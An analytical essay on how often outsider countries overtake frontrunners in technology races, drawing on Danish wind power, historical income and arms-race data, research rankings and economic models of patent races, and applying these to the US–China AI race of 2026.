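# When a middle-ranked country takes the lead in a technology race, and whether it could happen in AI

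## What counts as an unexpected lead?

A technology race is a contest between countries, or between firms based in them, for the best position in a technology that each side expects to bring wealth or power. The countries with the most money, engineers and customers usually start as favourites, but they sometimes lose to a country that few people had considered a contender.

Denmark's lead in wind power is one case. Sovacool and Sawin (2010), in *Creating Technological Momentum*, compared the American and Danish research programmes. The US government spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind research from 1975 to 1988, yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers supplied 45 percent of the world's turbine capacity. Nearly half of the American money in the 1970s went into a NASA and Department of Energy programme to build turbines of 3 to 5 megawatts, when commercial turbines produced about 100 kilowatts.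 Danish firms began with small machines and brought out new models every two or three years. Garud and Karnøe, in *Bricolage versus breakthrough*, called the Danish approach bricolage, meaning steady tinkering by many people, and the American approach a search for a breakthrough.

American and Danish turbines competed in California, where subsidies had set off a boom. American makers rushed out designs with too little testing. *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies* (Neij and Andersen, 2012) cites a count for 1985 in which 38 percent of the American turbines worked properly, against 98 percent of the Danish ones. The Danish figure covers only well-run machines, so the true difference was probably smaller. In 1985 European firms shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States, most of them Danish, according to Wind-Works' *IV. European Experience*.

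### Terms

The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached in a technology at a given time. A frontrunner is a country that informed observers expect to lead a given race, and an outsider is any other contender. An upset occurs when an outsider takes the lead from the frontrunners. Lead time is how long the second contender needs to match the performance the first has already reached.

A middle-ranked country has real industrial and scientific capacity but is well behind the frontrunners in resources for the race in question. In AI, that means any such country other than the United States and China. The more familiar term is "middle power", but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that scholars of international relations have never agreed on what it means. They define an AI middle power as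 a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some hold over how others' models are used, through its market, regional influence or rules. Their definition includes Kenya and Nigeria because of the laws they are drafting, but capacity matters more than rule-making in determining who could take the lead.

A "contingent challenger" (not an established term) is a contender whose lead depended on events that could have gone otherwise. Denmark is an example. From 1979 its government subsidised wind turbines for anyone who wanted one, and farmers and small entrepreneurs entered the market, which Neij and Andersen describe as an unforeseen effect that turned out to be essential. Denmark's lead also depended on the Californian boom, which the Danish government did not control. If the boom had come a few years later, American firms might have had time to test their machines. Deliberate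 policy also contributed to the Danish lead. The national test station at Risø, which opened in 1978, gave Danish makers technical help that their Dutch competitors did not get from a similar station.

### Four kinds of lead

People who say that a country "leads" in a technology may mean any of four things.

- It was first to a milestone. An inventor in Cleveland, Ohio, had the world's first automatic wind turbine running in 1888, a century before Danish firms beat American ones in California.
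- It has the best system. American firms have the strongest AI models in late 2026, but Chinese companies lead among models that anyone can download, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted.
- Its producers have the largest market share. Danish firms had it in wind turbines, although the largest number of turbines stood in California, which in the mid-1980s held 90 percent of the world's capacity.
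- It controls a part that others need, a position known as a chokepoint. The Netherlands has one in chip-making through the machine builder ASML, and has no leading AI laboratory.

The second kind is the hardest to judge, because "best" depends on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in a popular ranking for one type of programming, ahead of the top American models, while early overall assessments placed it behind them. Counts of papers and patents are a poor measure of any of the four kinds. China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford figures in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, but the strongest models were still American.

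Market share is usually the most practical measure for industrial history, because sales leave records. But the argument about AI is mostly about which country has the best system.

### Hindsight

Once a contender has won, its strengths are easy to find. Denmark now looks like the natural home of wind power because the engineer Johannes Juul built a three-bladed turbine at Gedser that ran from 1957 to 1967 and became the pattern for later Danish machines. Germany also had Ulrich Hütter's turbine of 1959, and the United States had wind turbine work in Cleveland, so historians could have pointed to a pioneer if either of those countries had won instead.

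So a contender's rank has to come from evidence that existed before the result, such as budgets, orders and forecasts. The twenty-to-one spending ratio only partly qualifies, because it includes spending up to 1988, by which time Danish firms had already taken over the Californian market. The American wind budget for 1979 is better evidence, since nearly 90 percent of it went to eight large aerospace companies and to defence contractors such as Boeing and General Electric. The US government evidently expected the aerospace industry to succeed. Karnøe, in *Technological innovation and industrial organization in the danish wind industry*, treats it as a paradox that this industry lost to low-tech makers from the Danish farm-machinery sector, who had very little public research money.

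The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recorded a more recent example, from AI, as it happened. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis's founder soon explained that a very talented small team with strong research had made up for much of its shortage of computing power. Anyone who reads only that explanation will think the result was predictable. The earlier forecast wasn't clearly wrong either, since K3 came close to the frontier without reaching it. Judgments about who has caught up can also become outdated within a few months, which is a reason to date every ranking.

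### Firms and countries

A lead may belong to a firm more than to the country that hosts it. In the 1990s it was already hard to assign parts of the wind industry to a single country. Gamesa Eolica built turbines in Spain under licence from the Danish firm Vestas. Later the Indian manufacturer Suzlon put research centres in the Netherlands and Germany and its international headquarters in Denmark. In AI, the usual example of this difficulty is Google DeepMind, a laboratory with British roots and, since Google bought it, an American owner. The research group Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both countries.

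Schwab and colleagues assign each developer to the country where it is headquartered. This is crude, but it tracks which government can license and tax the developer. Even that government does not direct the firm. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) notes that private companies play a leading role in advancing the AI frontier, so commercial incentives shape what they build and whom they sell to. It treats aligning those incentives with national security as a task for policy. For any national lead, it is useful to ask how much of it (the people, the facilities, the legal authority) would remain if the firm were sold.

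### The vocabulary of AI

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. Training compute is the number of calculations, or operations, this takes. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which OpenAI's competitor xAI released in 2025. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but if it is right, training Grok 4 took over twenty times as many operations as training GPT-4.

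AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of these calculations at the same time. Developers need them to train a model and then to run it for users. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute, so two developers with the same chips can produce models that perform quite differently.

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Developers of closed models keep these numbers private and sell access. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The frontier premium is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, which is what customers get for paying more.

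Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For a programming task, the valuable output often includes both the finished code and the record of how the stronger model read the existing program, found the fault, ran tests and tried another approach when one failed. A developer with a weaker model can collect many such records and use them to improve it with far less compute than the stronger model required.

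A frontier laboratory is a company that trains models at or near the frontier. Californian law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Schwab and colleagues used this definition and counted no frontier developer in any of their twenty jurisdictions at the end of July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada came closest, but their estimated training compute was still below the threshold. The threshold is rough, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, is also below it at 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

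In late 2026 American firms lead in AI, China is second, and every other country is well behind both. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a column on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports scores from an index of many tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

Estimates of how far the second contender trails depend a good deal on the method. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures lead time by finding which older closed model a new open model matches. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like an American model from February on short cyber-security tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer exercises, so AISI reported a lag of four to seven months. Epoch AI's broader index showed Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months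 between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. Differences in score can make the gap look much smaller. The Stanford report put the American advantage at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", but a month later CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. Scores also depend on the test. Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in late October, and according to 祁, a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old version dropped sharply on the new one. Lead time in months is therefore better for comparing races, because the same percentage can mean different things on different tests.

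### Whether being first would last

A change of leader would matter because the country with the best AI would be the first to use it in weapons, cyber operations and scientific research, and the rest of the world would be paying its companies. How much it would matter depends on whether the lead lasts, and people disagree sharply about that. At one extreme is the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 for a technological edge large enough to allow world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes writers who think that past a certain point the leader could keep or enlarge its advantage indefinitely. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since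 October 2025 as before, probably mainly because the company uses AI in its own research. If that continues, the country with the better models will also improve them faster, and its followers will fall further behind even as they make progress.

The sceptics doubt that anyone could keep such a lead to themselves. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough. He sees no reason to assume an American monopoly unless the advantage is decisive at once, and he recalls that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that being first with the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, and that coming second or third mattered much less in the Cold War. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)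 adds that states can steal models under current security, and that a country about to be left behind might turn to sabotage or even a military strike. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

That record is weaker evidence than it was, because followers caught up while they could learn from published methods and, to a disputed extent, from distillation, which American laboratories are now trying to block. But one year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for a permanent advantage, and 祁, who takes the prospect seriously, grants that the evidence does not yet establish a structural gap. The outcome depends on how fast the leader's methods spread compared with how fast the leader advances. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a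 leader with a follower six months behind, states, "Diffusion sets catch-up time, and speed keeps the lead." Six months is a short time in an ordinary industry, but it could be decisive if the leader's AI were doing years' worth of research in that time.

If an early lead compounds, a middle-ranked country has to get in front before the compounding starts, but could then keep its lead. If leads fade within a year, it has more time to get in front but gains less by doing so. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions, power shifted to the countries that spread a new technology through their whole economy, whether or not they had pioneered it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets his argument against the case for rapid transformation. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) draw the practical conclusion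 that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting other countries' frontier AI to good use. That would be a real achievement, though the best systems would remain in foreign hands.

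## How often do outsiders overtake the leaders?

Economists and historians have no standard list of technology races, with every entrant and winner, that would show how often outsiders win. The evidence comes from records compiled for other purposes, such as national incomes, weapons tests and counts of scientific papers. These records suggest that the overall leader seldom changes, and that when it does, the new leader is usually a large country.

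### National leadership since 1700

Income per head is a rough stand-in for a country's general level of technology. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) tabulates the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of it, in dollars at 1970 American prices.

| Country | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1950 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 440 | 400 | 831 | 1,773 | 4,396 |
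| Britain | 288 | 454 | 972 | 2,094 | 3,981 |
| United States | – | 372 | 764 | 3,211 | 6,055 |
| Japan | – | 251 | 251 | 585 | 4,419 |

The lead changed hands twice. The Dutch were 53 percent richer than the British in 1700, but Britain had passed them by 1820. This probably happened late in that period, because Adam Smith still described Holland as the richer country in 1776. Britain was 27 percent ahead of the United States in 1870 but far behind by 1950.

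The leader changed twice in 279 years, or about once every 140 years, which implies a roughly 7 percent chance of a change in any decade. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two events. If changes happened at random and at a constant rate, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from one every 39 years to one every 1,150 years. Both successful challengers had more people than the country they overtook, so the table is a better guide to China's prospects than to those of South Korea or France.

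Brezis and colleagues thought in 1993 that a third change might be under way, with Japan overtaking the United States. Japanese income had risen from 18 percent of the American level in 1950 to 73 percent in 1979, and at market exchange rates it was higher than American income for some years around 1990, when the yen was strong. But Japanese share and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and growth stayed slow for decades. Adjusted for prices, Japanese income never caught up and later fell further behind, so extrapolating from Japan's best decades would have given the wrong answer.

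### Do leaders fade or persist?

The British historian of technology Donald Cardwell thought that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period" (quoted in Human Progress' *Cardwells Cage and How to Break Free*). The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. In *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (1994), he argued that countries stop being creative because groups that expect to lose from an innovation use the political system to suppress it, and eventually succeed.

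Mokyr thinks that rivalry between states can hold these groups back. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012), he argues that a European country that blocked a new idea risked seeing a rival adopt it, and that inventors could move abroad if their own country treated them badly. Large closed empires such as China and the Ottoman state had less to fear from rivals and could not stay creative in the long run. So Europe as a whole could keep advancing even if each country led only briefly.

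The law is hard to test because "historically short" could mean thirty years or two hundred. It also doesn't identify the next leader. A middle-ranked country that waits for the United States to stagnate may see China take the lead instead.

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* They recorded which technologies people used in what are now more than 100 countries in 1000 BC, 0 AD and 1500 AD. For the two earlier dates, they looked for 12 basic technologies, including writing, wheeled vehicles and iron weapons. For 1500, they looked for 24, including paper, muskets, the magnetic compass and ships that could cross an ocean. They averaged the results within each of five sectors, then across the sectors, to give each country a score between 0 and 1. Korea in 1000 BC, for example, scored 0.6 because its people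 had farming, metalwork, pack animals and bronze weapons but no writing, vehicles or iron weapons.

Comin and colleagues then compared these scores with income per head in 2002. A country's score for 1500 explained 18 percent of the variation in income. The figure rose to 50 percent when they scored each country by where its present population's ancestors had lived, so that Australia's score came mostly from Europe. On this second measure, going from none of the technologies of 1500 to all of them was associated with an income 26 times as high in 2002. With controls for geography, the multiple was between 5.9 and 13.3. The scores for 1000 BC and 0 AD predicted a country's position in 1500, but had no robust link with its income in 2002. They favour the explanation that new technologies build on old ones, so a country that already has many can adopt the next one more cheaply.

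The order at the top can still change a good deal. Comin and colleagues compared four old civilisations. In 1000 BC Western Europe had the lowest score of the four, 0.65, against 0.9 for China and 0.95 for the Middle East. By 1500 Western Europe was first with 0.94, while China had 0.88 and the Middle East 0.7. The gaps between these civilisations were small compared with their lead over most of the world. Membership of the leading group seems to change slowly, while the order within it changes faster. This is mildly encouraging for a middle-ranked country, which is usually in the group already.

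The headline numbers probably overstate the persistence. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways, so a hundred countries may amount to far fewer independent cases. Conley and Kelly (2024) argue in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that many studies of this type may therefore be reporting spurious correlations. When *Understanding persistence* (2020) added controls for world regions and geographical trends to 25 such studies, the work of Comin and colleagues retained the least of its original effect. *Another, Simpler Look*, a direct reply to that work, compared the rankings of eight to eleven regions over up to ten thousand years and found them fairly stable only for limited periods.

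Comin and colleagues think their results explain the past better than they predict the future. In their index of modern technology use, based on data from 1970 to 2002, China scored 0.33 and Western Europe 0.71. A forecast from those scores would have missed China's rise.

### Strategic races in the twentieth century

National averages are little help in predicting who wins a particular race. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. He also estimated the lead times, meaning the gaps between first and second place.

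| Technology | First | Second | Third | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Britain, 1952 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | Britain, 1957 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | France, 1965 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | China, 2003 | 1 month |
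| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | Britain, 1968 | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | Britain, 1979 | 60 months |

The superpowers took the first two places every time. The third country followed the first by five to nine years in five of the races, and by 42 years in human spaceflight. Some of the third-place countries also relied on a superpower. Britain bought its missiles from the United States, and Shulman (2011) points out that its first atomic test came after British scientists had worked on the American bomb project.

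Several of the lead times are debatable. The 49 months for the atomic bomb are firm, since Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American test to 16 July 1945 and the Soviet one to 29 August 1949. But the gap might have been longer if Soviet spies had not penetrated the American project. Bostrom's 36 months for the hydrogen bomb end with a Soviet test in 1955, the first in which fusion supplied most of the power. If the cruder Soviet device of 1953 counts, the gap was about nine months.

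No middle-ranked country came first in any of the six races, but that doesn't mean the chance was zero. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a chance of one in eight, or about 12 percent, that some middle-ranked country comes first in a given race. The estimate is very uncertain. If the true chance were 39 percent per race, six misses in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The races also weren't independent, because four of them depended on large rockets, and a country without a rocket industry couldn't compete in any of those four.

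The estimate is also a poor guide to technology in general, because Bostrom chose races that both superpowers were determined to win. These are presumably the hardest for any other country to win. Danish turbine makers, for example, never faced an opponent that treated wind power as a matter of national survival. AI in late 2026 is closer to Bostrom's cases than to wind power in this respect, so his selection may be less of a problem for AI.

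### Who leads in research today?

Most technologies have no single event, like a bomb test, that shows when a country has succeeded. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a government-backed think tank, therefore ranks countries by their research. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), published in The Strategist in March, presents the latest edition of the ranking, which covers 74 technologies. For each technology, ASPI counts how many of the most-cited 10 percent of papers from 2021 to 2025 came from each country.

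China leads in 69 of the 74 technologies, and the United States leads in the other five. The European Union would lead in three if it counted as one country, according to The Strategist. Some middle-ranked countries are well placed behind the leaders. South Korea is in the top five in 36 technologies, up from 32 in the previous edition, and Britain is in the top five in 40, down from 48. India is second, ahead of the United States, in 16. Japan, a major challenger in 1993, is in the top five in only three, down from ten a decade ago.

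Research leadership has changed hands much faster than Maddison's income data would suggest. ASPI's 2024 edition covered 64 technologies, and ACS's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reports that China led in three of them in 2003–2007 and in 57 two decades later. At least 54 fields therefore changed leaders. Those gains all went to one country with more than a billion people, and the middle-ranked countries stayed where they were, though many observers in 2005 would have called China's rise an upset.

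Highly cited papers, like patents, are an imperfect proxy for technological strength. ASPI intends them to measure research effort, which may indicate what a country will be able to do later, rather than what it can do now. In natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, China has just taken first place from the United States, yet American companies still have the strongest AI models. Companies often keep their most valuable methods secret, so those methods don't show up in citation counts. A raw count also favours countries with many researchers, so a middle-ranked country could hold a very valuable position without coming near the top of this table. The Netherlands, for example, leads in none of the 74 technologies, although chipmakers everywhere depend on ASML's machines.

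Other measures show a smaller gap between the two leaders. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* combines public and commercial data on 25 countries in five sectors. Its summary describes the claim that China has far surpassed the United States as sweeping.

### The missing denominator

The success rate of challengers is the number of upsets divided by the number of attempts. Historians know a fair amount about the upsets, because winners leave factories, archives and memoirs, but they know much less about the failed attempts. Suppose they can name ten upsets and ten failures, which looks like a success rate of 50 percent. If another 180 challengers failed and nobody wrote about them, the true rate is 5 percent.

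Bostrom's table has this gap because it lists only states that acquired at least one of the six technologies. Sweden worked on an atomic bomb after the Second World War and gave up, so it does not appear. South Africa appears because it built a bomb, with a note that it also tested a satellite launcher in 1989 and cancelled the project in 1994. Without the bomb, its failure in space would be missing too. Industrial history probably has more such gaps, since a company that gives up trying to catch up in chips or aircraft has little reason to publish the details.

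Comin and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because advanced societies leave more records than others. They counted a technology as absent only if they had direct evidence of its absence. A study of technology races could take similar care by starting from old budgets and national plans and following every programme to its end, whether or not it succeeded.

How often outsiders succeed depends on what counts as an attempt. Many governments never enter a race because their advisers tell them it is hopeless. Upsets look very rare if these governments count as failures, but leaving them out limits the success rate to countries that already had some reason for confidence. That rate will be too high for a typical middle-ranked country.

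Successes can also go unrecorded. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may resemble AI more than bombs do because they need no new physical infrastructure, though the comparison is weaker now that AI developers need enormous data centres. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Academic researchers discovered its two central methods in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers working for the British government had known them since the early 1970s. Britain kept this secret until 1997, so for about twenty years anyone listing technology races would have credited the wrong country.

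## How far can luck carry a small contender?

There are too few historical cases to estimate reliably how often upsets happen, but we can use probability theory to work out what the rate should depend on. Since the 1970s, economists have built many models of races, mostly of firms competing for a patent. The same arithmetic applies to countries, although a government can keep paying for a race that would bankrupt a company.

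### One breakthrough

Suppose a single breakthrough decides the race, and each contender's chance of making it in any month is constant and proportional to its effort. Past effort doesn't improve a contender's chance, just as last month's lottery tickets don't help win this month's draw. Economists call such a race memoryless, and Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) is an early model of one.

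The rates of independent contenders add. If one laboratory makes such breakthroughs at an average rate of 0.1 per year and another at 0.025, their combined rate is 0.125, and the average wait for a breakthrough from either is eight years. When it comes, the smaller laboratory has a 0.025 / 0.125, or 20 percent, chance of having made it, which is also its share of the total effort. With any number of contenders, each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

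If two frontrunners each have 45 percent of the world's effort and ten outsiders have 1 percent each, any particular outsider has one chance in a hundred, but the chance that some outsider wins is one in ten. Over twenty separate races with these odds, the chance of at least one upset is 88 percent, while a given outsider has only an 18 percent chance of winning even once. So history can include several upsets even if any one country thinking of entering faces very long odds.

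These figures change a lot if chances aren't proportional to effort. If doubling the effort quadruples the chance, perhaps because large teams can run experiments that small ones can't, each outsider's chance falls from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent. If it takes four times the effort to double the chance, each outsider's chance rises to 4.3 percent, and the ten together have 43 percent. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) assume diminishing returns, since promising ideas and talented researchers may be in short supply. That is plausible for much of research, but in some races a country that can't afford one full-sized attempt has no chance, whatever its share of total effort.

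### Several breakthroughs

Luck is less help in a long race, because it has to last. Let p be the outsider's chance of making the next advance before its rival does, and let q = 1 − p. The first side to make n advances wins. The outsider's chance of winning is the sum, for every k from 0 to n − 1, of

C(n − 1 + k, k) × p^n × q^k

Here k is the number of advances the rival makes before it loses, and C(n − 1 + k, k) is the number of possible orders of the advances, given that the outsider makes the last one.

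In a race to two advances with p = 0.1, the outsider can win by making the first two, with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. It can also split the first two with its rival and make the third, which can happen in two orders, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent. Its total chance of winning is 2.8 percent.

| Outsider's chance of each advance | Race to 1 | Race to 2 | Race to 3 | Race to 5 |
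|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 1 in 80 million |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

A contender with a 40 percent chance of making each advance still has a more than 20 percent chance of winning a race to five advances. A contender with a 10 percent chance of making each advance has a less than 0.1 percent chance of winning the same race. Luck can therefore decide a race between near-equals, but a small contender will rarely win a long race by luck.

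The table treats the outsider's competitors as a single rival, which understates its chances if the frontrunners keep their results from each other. Suppose the outsider has 10 percent of the effort and two frontrunners have 45 percent each. Neither frontrunner can use the other's advances, so the outsider wins a race to two advances 4.0 percent of the time instead of 2.8 percent, and a race to five 0.39 percent of the time instead of 0.09 percent. Its odds are still poor, but more than four times better in the longer race.

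How fast results spread matters even more. If every advance becomes common knowledge before anyone makes the next, the contenders start each stage from the same point and only the last stage decides the winner. An outsider with a 10 percent chance of making each advance then has a 10 percent chance of winning a race of any length. If instead an advance helps its owner make the next one, as AI that speeds up AI research would, the leader's chance rises with each success and the table overstates the outsider's chance.

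The value of p also can't be inferred directly from a budget. Denmark's wind research budget was about a twentieth of the American one. If that had given Danish firms 1 chance in 21 of making each advance, they would have won a race to five advances about once in 38,000 tries. Nobody knows exactly how many advances the wind race involved, but it is much easier to believe that Danish funding produced more progress per dollar than that Danish firms were lucky several times in a row.

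### When rivals give up

So far we have assumed that each contender's effort is fixed, but in practice a contender that falls behind may slow down or quit. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, show how strong this effect is when luck plays no part. The winner often behaves as if it had no rival, because the loser can see that it would lose and gives up. The contender that starts in front does not always win, because the result also depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A middle-ranked country could be the favourite in such a race if it were patient and efficient enough.

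In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found that a tiny head start can end a race even when discovery is random. In their example, two firms want a patent that is valuable enough to make one research programme profitable, but not two. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and neither firm can work faster than the other. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where it expects to break even despite the competition. After that it will never leave, and its rival would lose money by staying. The rival can foresee this, so it quits at the outset. This is called ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

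The rival may still have a nearly even chance of winning when it quits. It quits because it can never become the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues stress is different from having no chance of getting lucky. In their models, followers keep competing only if they have some chance of taking the lead.

Dividing the race into stages can create that prospect. A follower that reaches an intermediate discovery first can end up with better odds than the former leader, which may then quit. In the simple race to two, a contender with a 30 percent chance of each advance has a 51 percent chance of winning once it has made the first, making it the narrow favourite. A contender with a 10 percent chance of each advance has only a 19 percent chance of winning at the same point.

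An outsider's chance of winning depends partly on whether either side would quit after a setback. If only the outsider would quit after losing the first advance, its chance in the race to two falls from 2.8 percent to 1.9 percent. But if its rival would also quit, the first advance settles the race, and the outsider's chance rises to 10 percent. This offers little hope to a middle-ranked country in AI, since neither the United States nor China seems likely to abandon the race after one setback.

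Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind drops out. A follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader has chosen to take only one.

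Invented figures can illustrate how often this succeeds. Suppose the prize is 100, a slow period costs 4 and a fast one costs 10. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. If both finish together with the same total progress, a coin toss decides the winner. For neither firm to have a reason to change its plan, the leader must go slowly 20 percent of the time and the follower must sprint 12 percent of the time. The follower therefore draws level in 2.4 percent of cases and wins half of those. On average it gains nothing, because the cost of sprinting equals its expected winnings from doing so.

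Falling behind discourages a follower less when progress is partly random. Grossman and Shapiro studied a two-stage race in which success at each stage depends partly on luck. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up. The follower is most likely to quit if the fixed costs are high, the prize is small or the firms are impatient. In their simulations, no firm responded to falling behind by working harder, although they show that this is possible in theory. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) also found that the leader makes more effort and that both sides' efforts rise as the gap narrows. If this is right, the table above overstates the outsider's chances, because the outsider's share of the effort would shrink once it fell behind.

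But this result depends on the assumption that past work has no value within a stage. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops that assumption. In its model, a firm's chance of success at any moment depends on its current spending and the knowledge it has built up. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can spend a little less because that knowledge still adds to its chance of success, so the follower eventually spends more than the leader. The follower may still spend less at first if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the one before. Doraszelski cites several empirical studies in which the firm that was behind tried to catch up, at least in some cases.

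His two examples are less encouraging for small contenders. In 2000 the start-up Transmeta unveiled a chip that used very little power, and Intel, the industry giant, promised to match it the following year, so the laggard that fought back was the richer company. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the public Human Genome Project, which then moved its target date up from 2005 to 2003. Doraszelski counts Celera, the underdog, as the winner, but the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, so it is probably fairer to call the race a draw.

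Laboratory experiments give mixed support to the theory of discouragement. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races based on the 1983 model, but with an extra point for each player whenever both invested. Players who started two or four points ahead in a race to 16 won about 95 percent of the time. Since luck played no part in these races, the few upsets came from the players' own choices. Followers invested about half as much as players who were level, although the theory predicts that anyone two points behind will give up at once. In an earlier experiment by Zizzo, which Kassab and Xie review, leaders did not invest more than followers. The players were competing for a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence of how a government would behave.

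The biggest difficulty in applying this work to countries is its assumption that the loser gets nothing, or much less than the winner. An atomic bomb was worth having even for Britain, the third country to build one. A middle-ranked country may stay in the AI race for similar reasons. Staying in lets it benefit from good luck, but a country content with third place may choose a cheap, safe programme that has little chance of coming first.

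### Gambling from behind

A contender can choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. For example, a laggard that expects to finish 10 points behind the leader, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 5 points, would win 2.3 percent of the time if the possible results follow a bell curve. A riskier plan with the same average result but a standard deviation of 20 points would win 31 percent of the time. Even a plan that finishes 15 points behind on average would win 23 percent of the time with that much spread. If only the winner gets a prize, the extra risk does the laggard little harm, because losing by 40 points is no worse than losing by 10.

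Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, proved a result of this type for an endless race. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under some conditions, both gamble while the race is close, so one of them soon becomes dominant. Cabral and Anderson assume that players can change only the spread of their results, not the average, and can never quit.

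*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) removes both restrictions. Each contender can work steadily or make a risky move, which may have a better or worse average result than steady work. The follower always gambles, however poor the average result, until it is so far behind that it quits. It stays in the race from further behind if the prize is larger or the running cost is lower. The leader works steadily if the risky move is worse on average, and gambles too if it is much better. If the risky move is only slightly better, the leader gambles only when the follower is close to quitting, in the hope of driving it out.

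In Liu's basic model, only the contender in front can make the final discovery, so a follower gambles to take the lead. If nobody can gamble, the slightest lead makes the other side quit, as in the 1983 model. A middle-ranked country may be in this position if the most promising risky experiments need more equipment than it has. The leading countries also have companies that are behind. An American AI company in fourth place has the same reason to gamble as a French or Korean one, and usually more money to do it with.

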